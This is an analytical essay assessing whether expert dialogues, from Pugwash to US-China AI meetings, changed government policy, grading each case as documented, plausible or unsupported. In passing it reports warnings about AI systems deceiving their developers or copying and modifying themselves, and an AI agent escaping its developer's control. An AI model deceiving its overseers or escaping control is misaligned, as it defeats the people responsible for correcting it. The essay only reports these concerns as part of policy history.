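The arguments for and against expert dialogues matter only if the meetings affect what governments do. It is hard to establish whether they do. A government may adopt an idea because scientists persuaded it, because its own officials thought of the same thing, or because the idea was easy to adopt and already popular. In each case, the organisers can point to a statement from the meetings and a later government decision that resembles it.

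### Five tests

Five tests help to separate influence from coincidence.

- Timing: the experts discussed the idea before the government adopted it, and nobody else had made it common earlier.
- Access: at least one participant could reach the people who made the decision.
- Wording: the official text shares distinctive phrases or details with the experts' text.
- Testimony: officials, preferably ones with nothing to gain, say that the dialogue influenced them.
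- Rival causes: no other explanation accounts for the decision equally well.

Most dialogues will often pass the first two tests, because convenors invite well-connected people and choose topical subjects. Matching words are better evidence, but only if the words are unusual. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a dialogue influenced a statement, and that such influence would produce matching words nine times out of ten. If the phrase was so common that it would have appeared six times out of ten without the dialogue's influence, finding it raises the chance of influence only to 39 percent. If it would otherwise have appeared one time in twenty, the chance rises to 89 percent.

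A claim that a dialogue influenced a decision counts here as documented if records or other direct evidence link the two and no other cause explains the decision as well. The claim is plausible if timing, access and at least one other test point to the dialogue, but another cause explains the decision about equally well. Otherwise the claim is unsupported, though it may still be true.

These tests are best at detecting direct influence on a decision. Kraft's (2018) study of Pugwash distinguishes this from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy. The second kind may matter more, but it leaves less evidence.

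### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Hopes that AI dialogues will change national policy often rest on the precedent of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957. Noema's article on the IDAIS meeting in Venice credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties and presents IDAIS as a similar exchange. Researchers have studied one of those treaties, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, enough to test whether Pugwash influenced it.

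The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, which they later cut to one. American scientists wanted to limit defences for two reasons. If one country could shoot down incoming warheads, the other's cheapest response would be to build more of them. And in a crisis, a country with defences would be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only the few missiles its enemy had left.

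Pugwash's supporters believe that American scientists convinced Soviet scientists of this, and that the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. There is good evidence for the first step. According to von Hippel's *Arms control physics*, American scientists proposed a treaty to Soviet colleagues in 1964. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical that January but more sympathetic later in the year, after informal meetings with Americans. The case study relies mainly on the work of Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell.

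The contacts continued for years. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today. A smaller group, whose leading American was the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, also grew out of Pugwash. A record in the National Security Archive of one of the group's December meetings in Moscow lists ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin" among the subjects.

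The second step, from the scientists to the Soviet leaders, is much harder to prove. Some of the scientists knew the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, or members of the commission on arms control, and one Pugwash participant was a KGB agent who could have reported to the leadership. But there is very little evidence of what any of them told the leaders about missile defence. Soviet officials came to use the American argument, but they may have believed it or used it as an easy way to tell Washington that they were ready to negotiate.

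In a September 1972 report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, listed six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, as results of Pugwash proposals (Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). He wrote the report to persuade the Soviet authorities to keep supporting the group. A modern organiser applying for a grant has the same motive to claim credit for a treaty.

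Scholars disagree about how much to conclude from this. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits Pugwash and the Doty group with a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, concludes more cautiously that transnational groups "at times played a crucial role" by supplying information and ideas to a closed society. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that American strategists and scientists developed the idea at home, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. On this account, Soviet leaders could have learned the argument from American officials even without Pugwash.

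Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. Brezhnev wanted an arms control success, and Soviet engineers may already have concluded that missile defence would not work. The Forum case study gives about equal odds that the leaders would have accepted limits anyway and that they needed the scientists' argument, yet it calls the treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. One reader objected that this was hard to reconcile with the study's own view that the leaders were already strongly inclined to agree. The objection is fair, since a one-in-two chance that the scientists' argument mattered is encouraging but doesn't establish a success.

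The scientists deserve even less credit on the American side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, did not share the scientists' view of missile defence. They thought the United States was better at it and wanted to build twelve sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then supported strict limits to stop the Soviet Union from building defences that Congress would not let the United States build. They also wanted a clause that would let the United States leave the treaty later, which it did in 2002.

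The Soviet decision is therefore a plausible but undocumented case of influence. Researchers also chose it because it looked like a success. The Forum study defends this choice on the grounds that a few major successes may account for most of the value of such meetings. That is a good reason to study Pugwash, but the case does not show what a typical dialogue achieves.

China's own experience of Pugwash is a less familiar precedent. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses research by the historian Gordon Barrett on the Chinese scientists who attended until 1964. The Communist Party selected them for political reliability, told them what to say and questioned them when they came home. Barrett thinks Beijing used the meetings to hide its plans for a nuclear weapon, and China left Pugwash after testing one. John Krige, one of the reviewers, replies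 that other countries' participants had national strategies too, and that Barrett offers no evidence that Western scientists were fooled. Lodovica Clavarino concludes from the case that a government can influence a network of scientists as well as be influenced by one.

### The seismic stations of 1986

The evidence is much clearer for a later Cold War project. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground nuclear tests, partly because the two governments could not agree on how to detect them. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviet Union could weaken the seismic signal of an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern. The Soviet government distrusted American demands for inspections on its territory.

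The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but President Reagan would not join him. The following May, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries build seismic stations around each other's test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. They used instruments that record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally need, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies. The teams also set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how the local rock carries the signal.

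This account comes from *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three participants. They have a stake in the story, but the stations existed and the dates are close together. Gorbachev may have wanted to show that a test ban could be checked, but his government seems unlikely to have admitted an American environmental group's instruments if nobody had proposed it. The decision to let them in is documented as an effect of the workshop.

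The effect on American policy is less certain. Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986, but the Senate did not support a halt until 1992. President George H. W. Bush signed one into law that October. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, which probably did more to bring about the halt than the seismometers did.

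The same network of scientists produced another result that is easier to trace. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The two governments later made a deal along these lines. By 2013 it had used up the uranium from about 20,000 warheads and supplied roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. Conditions were unusually good, because Moscow needed the money and Washington feared that the uranium would reach the black market, but Neff's idea was also specific and he gave it to somebody who could act on it.

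Von Hippel and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and visits attract far more attention from governments than papers do. An AI dialogue could apply this by having American and Chinese researchers test the same published model together, with officials watching.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A Soviet physicist who convinced Brezhnev had convinced the man who could stop the nuclear weapons programme, because the government owned the weapons. Companies build AI models, so an American official whom a scientist persuades to delay a dangerous one must still persuade or compel the company that built it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, gives this difference as one of five reasons why arms control is an imperfect model for AI. He adds that many companies are competing, so more people have to take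 part.

The other major difference is that AI agreements are harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders, and in 1979 a Norwegian seismic array detected a Soviet test in Kazakhstan of only half a kiloton. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal at such a distance. The scientists of 1986 had a mature method for detecting tests and needed permission to use it, but methods for checking AI agreements still need years of research.

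Sullivan also points out that governments largely knew what a nuclear weapon could do, while experts disagree about how capable AI will become and how soon. Pugwash scientists therefore did not first have to persuade officials that the bomb would work.

Evangelista doubts that the lessons of Pugwash transfer easily to China, even on nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists had little contact with Americans, so each meeting gave their leaders rare information, whereas Chinese scientists have many other sources. The Soviet economy was in relative decline and Soviet leaders wanted to save money, while China's economy has grown relative to the American one. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet scientists had, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice over the security establishment's objections.

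### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The best example for supporters of expert dialogues is the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle earlier. Shortly before the Geneva talks that May, Brookings wrote that both teams thought humans must "maintain control over" the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had relevant contacts, and this wording is close to the later wording.

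But diplomats already knew this kind of wording well. Sullivan recalls that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), experts named nuclear command and control as a possible point of agreement a year before the Lima meeting. The matching wording is therefore weak evidence that the dialogues changed policy, as in the first of the two calculations above.

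American officials also wanted the commitment for their own reasons. The Washington Times (2024) listed it among their aims in June 2024, and ThePrint reported that Washington had pressed Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks. So if the dialogue changed anyone's position, it was probably China's. No Chinese official has publicly explained the decision.

Sullivan's testimony is the most valuable because he was in office at the time. He says the statement took more than a year to negotiate and does not credit any unofficial group with it. He calls Track II discussions valuable but says they cannot replace direct contact between governments. The lack of credit does not prove that the dialogue had no effect, since a former official arguing for more official diplomacy has little reason to share credit.

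According to Sullivan, the statement was not easy to agree on, even though it is nonbinding (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2026) and few people want a computer to start a nuclear war. He says that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing to this one put some distance between China and Russia. If he is right, a Chinese expert who could assure colleagues that the proposal was not a trick would have been useful. It is plausible that an expert did this, but nobody has shown it.

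### China's safety association, framework and company pledges

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has the closest personal links to the dialogues. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American research group that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. All three have signed IDAIS statements, and Yao co-founded the series.

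The timing is also consistent with the dialogues having had an influence. Wasil and Durgin noted in 2024 that China had not announced plans for a formal AI safety institute. In September that year, the IDAIS scientists in Venice called for an international body of national safety authorities, which would have needed a Chinese member. The association appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, so either that date is wrong or the association appeared in Paris before it was formally founded.

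People who sit on both bodies may have carried the idea from one to the other, but they may equally have joined both because they were already worried about AI. Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments in March 2023 and a statement on the risk of extinction from AI that May. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The first IDAIS meeting took place three months later, so it was not the source of his concern. Britain and the United States had also set up institutes before CnAISDA was founded, which gave the Chinese government a reason to encourage an equivalent if it wanted to be represented alongside them. It is plausible that the dialogues influenced CnAISDA, perhaps most in its foreign contacts.

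The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2025, is weaker evidence that the dialogues change policy. Xu describes it as guidance on categories of risk and on countermeasures across an AI system's life cycle. It covers loss of control more fully than the first version, and it came out after a warning at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai about AI systems deceiving their developers.

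The idea was already in official Chinese texts, though. In July 2023, before IDAIS existed, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said humanity must be able to "press the stop button". The 2024 Chinese standard that Wasil and Durgin quote also warns about models that can deceive humans or copy or modify themselves, and the IDAIS scientists gave the same warning in Beijing that March. The standard's drafters might have read the first IDAIS statement, but they could have found the same worries in published research by Chinese and foreign scientists.

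There is no evidence that the dialogues put loss of control into the framework. People involved in the framework told Matt Sheehan that they had not yet made up their minds about loss of control, and by his account they did not mention a dialogue. The dialogues could still have had an influence, since expert meetings could have helped these people decide, and Concordia AI, which takes part in the dialogues, also sits on national standards committees.

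The voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies made through an industry alliance in December 2024 are no better evidence that the dialogues change policy. Zhipu's chief executive had earlier signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing. But developers from several countries, including China, had made similar promises to governments in Seoul in May 2024, and those promises are a simpler explanation for the commitments.

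The IDAIS language is easier to recognise in Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework of July 2025, which pairs red lines with early-warning indicators. That pairing is more distinctive than a general promise of safety, and the laboratory was a partner of the IDAIS meeting that month. IDAIS may plausibly have influenced the laboratory, but the framework is not a change in national policy.

### Looking for American cases

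Most accounts of influence concern China, perhaps because Western organisers are keen to show that Beijing listens. American policy deserves the same search.

The dialogues may have led to the decision to put AI on the agenda when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023. A former senior US official who took part in the Thailand dialogue on military AI told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the summit's seven results without Track II. The official said the subject was complicated, and officials on both sides had to be comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

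This testimony is the most direct in any of the AI cases, and it describes a believable mechanism. But it comes from an anonymous participant who was defending the meetings and claimed only "some degree of confidence". Biden had just issued a sweeping executive order on AI, and his administration was promoting international norms for military use of AI, so American officials had little need for outsiders to tell them that AI mattered. According to Gewirtz, Beijing was responding to world opinion. Unofficial contacts, including Kissinger's discussions with Xi that year, may still have helped on the Chinese side.

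The same dialogue changed how some participants thought. After finding that their Chinese counterparts preferred broad principles, the Americans used simulated accidents to show that principles would not be enough for two armed forces to know what to do. The former official called this a "big eye-opener" for the Chinese. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, said the two teams had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. In another session, a Chinese official shocked the Americans by suggesting, possibly as a joke, a 75 percent safety level. The Americans asked whether a 25 percent risk of an accident was acceptable.

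By May 2024 the group had moved on to standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. The American members' meetings with Pentagon staff are good evidence of access, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon adopted a standard from the group.

American rules for companies have mostly gone against the scientists' advice. IDAIS asked for compulsory measures, but the federal framework of June 2026 is voluntary. The scientists may have influenced individual officials, but there is no evidence that they changed a federal decision.

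Evangelista argues that the countries differed partly because respect for scientists in the Soviet Union gave a few of them privileged access to the leadership, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups. The American response to the seismic project came first from the House of Representatives, which could act against the president's wishes. Today's AI dialogues have few known links to Congress, where the committee chairs most interested in Chinese AI want less contact with Chinese companies.

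### The decisions of 2026

The May 2026 decision to resume official AI talks came after several Chinese experts had publicly asked for something similar. AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. In Munich the next month, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model explains the timing of the decision better than the dialogues do. American and Chinese experts had wanted official talks since the first round in Geneva, but the governments held none for two years. The claim that the dialogues caused the decision is therefore unsupported.

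The dialogues may have had more influence on what the governments agreed to do next. On 12 May, before the Beijing summit had produced any agreement on AI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents, along with joint or parallel exercises. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning among subjects suitable for cooperation. Bessent proposed an alert system in September, and the governments announced an incident channel five days later.

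It is plausible that the dialogues influenced the incident channel. The experts' work on it was early and specific, and Xiao's centre has sent summaries of its dialogue with Brookings to government departments. But there is also a strong case that officials thought of the channel themselves, since American and Soviet leaders had set up a hotline in 1963 and OpenAI's escaped agent had shown why one might be needed for AI. The case for the dialogues' influence would be much stronger if the governments adopted an unusual detail from the experts' work, such as a trigger based on the Brookings and Tsinghua definitions of loss of control.

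One joint scientific project, the International AI Safety Report, has clearly reached the Chinese policy debate. In an essay published on the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report as evidence that AI was advancing quickly and that its risks had become a global issue. The report may not have changed any minds at the think tank, but the citation shows that Chinese advisers can use it to support an argument for cooperation, which is the kind of influence on opinion that Kraft describes.

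### The cases compared

| Decision | Best evidence of influence | Rival explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet acceptance of limits on missile defence, 1972 | Soviet scientists changed their minds and had access to leaders | Leaders doubted the technology and wanted an agreement | Plausible |
| Soviet permission for American seismic stations, 1986 | Approval within days of a proposal at a workshop | Gorbachev already wanted to promote a test ban | Documented |
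| US halt to nuclear tests, 1992 | A workshop participant worked on an early measure in Congress | The end of the Cold War | Plausible |
| AI on the Biden-Xi agenda, 2023 | An anonymous participant and former US official says so | Biden's own priorities; world opinion | Plausible |
| Statement on human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Experts had agreed on similar words | A familiar idea and a year of official negotiation | Plausible |
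| Founding of CnAISDA, 2025 | Three of its leaders signed IDAIS statements | Earlier convictions; institutes in other countries | Plausible |
| Loss of control in China's framework, 2025 | Dialogue participants sit on standards bodies | The idea was in Chinese official texts by 2023 | Unsupported |
| Safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies, 2024 | One developer's head had signed the red lines | The Seoul commitments | Unsupported |
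| Return to official talks, May 2026 | Chinese experts had called for cooperation | Alarm over Mythos | Unsupported |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Chinese experts proposed it four months earlier | Cold War hotlines; the Hugging Face breach | Plausible |
| US federal rules for frontier developers, 2026 | None | Domestic politics and industry | Unsupported |

The only documented case is forty years old and does not involve AI. A list like this also overstates the dialogues' influence, because it includes only decisions that governments made and that some expert had wanted. It leaves out the experts' requests that the two governments have not met. Neither government spends a third of its AI research funding on safety or denies market access to countries that fail an international audit, and the two have not agreed on red lines.

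The governments accepted only a principle about nuclear weapons and a promise to warn each other, neither of which slows down AI developers. This may be because experts succeed when leaders already lean their way, as leaders may have done with the ABM Treaty. The evidence fits equally well with the possibility that governments would have taken these steps anyway and experts merely happened to suggest them.

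### Why secrecy hides success and failure

Deniability lets experts test ideas more easily, but it also makes those ideas harder to trace. American officials who borrow a proposal from a Track II paper don't need to say where it came from, and Chinese officials have good reason not to, since admitting that Americans helped shape a policy could be dangerous. The Chatham House rule keeps most participants from identifying the source themselves. A policy that the dialogues did influence could therefore look like one the government reached alone.

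Failure is just as hard to detect. If nothing changes after ten meetings, the organisers can say the effect is confidential or will come later. Participants who think the meetings helped have some reason to hint at it, as the former official did to DefenseScoop. Those who found them useless can stop going, and most will never write about it. Public testimony therefore probably makes the dialogues look more effective than they are.

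Even decades from now, it may not be clear whether the dialogues changed national policy. Evangelista had access to the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, but historians still can't say whether scientists were decisive in the Soviet decision on missile defence. Comparable Chinese files may stay closed for much longer. In 2019, six decades after the first Pugwash meeting, Clavarino called Pugwash's impact on nuclear policy probably the hardest question about the organisation.

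Convenors could make a dialogue's influence on policy easier to judge without breaking any confidences. Before each round of official talks, they could deposit with a library a dated list of their proposals and the officials who had received them, sealed for ten years. An outsider could write a second list of proposals using only newspapers and published research. If the governments then adopted details that appeared only on the first list, the evidence of influence would be much stronger than in any AI case so far.

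Former officials could help sooner. Kimmel found seven who were willing to rate topics for talks with China. He or another researcher could ask them which Track II papers they read in office and whether they ever changed a document because of one.
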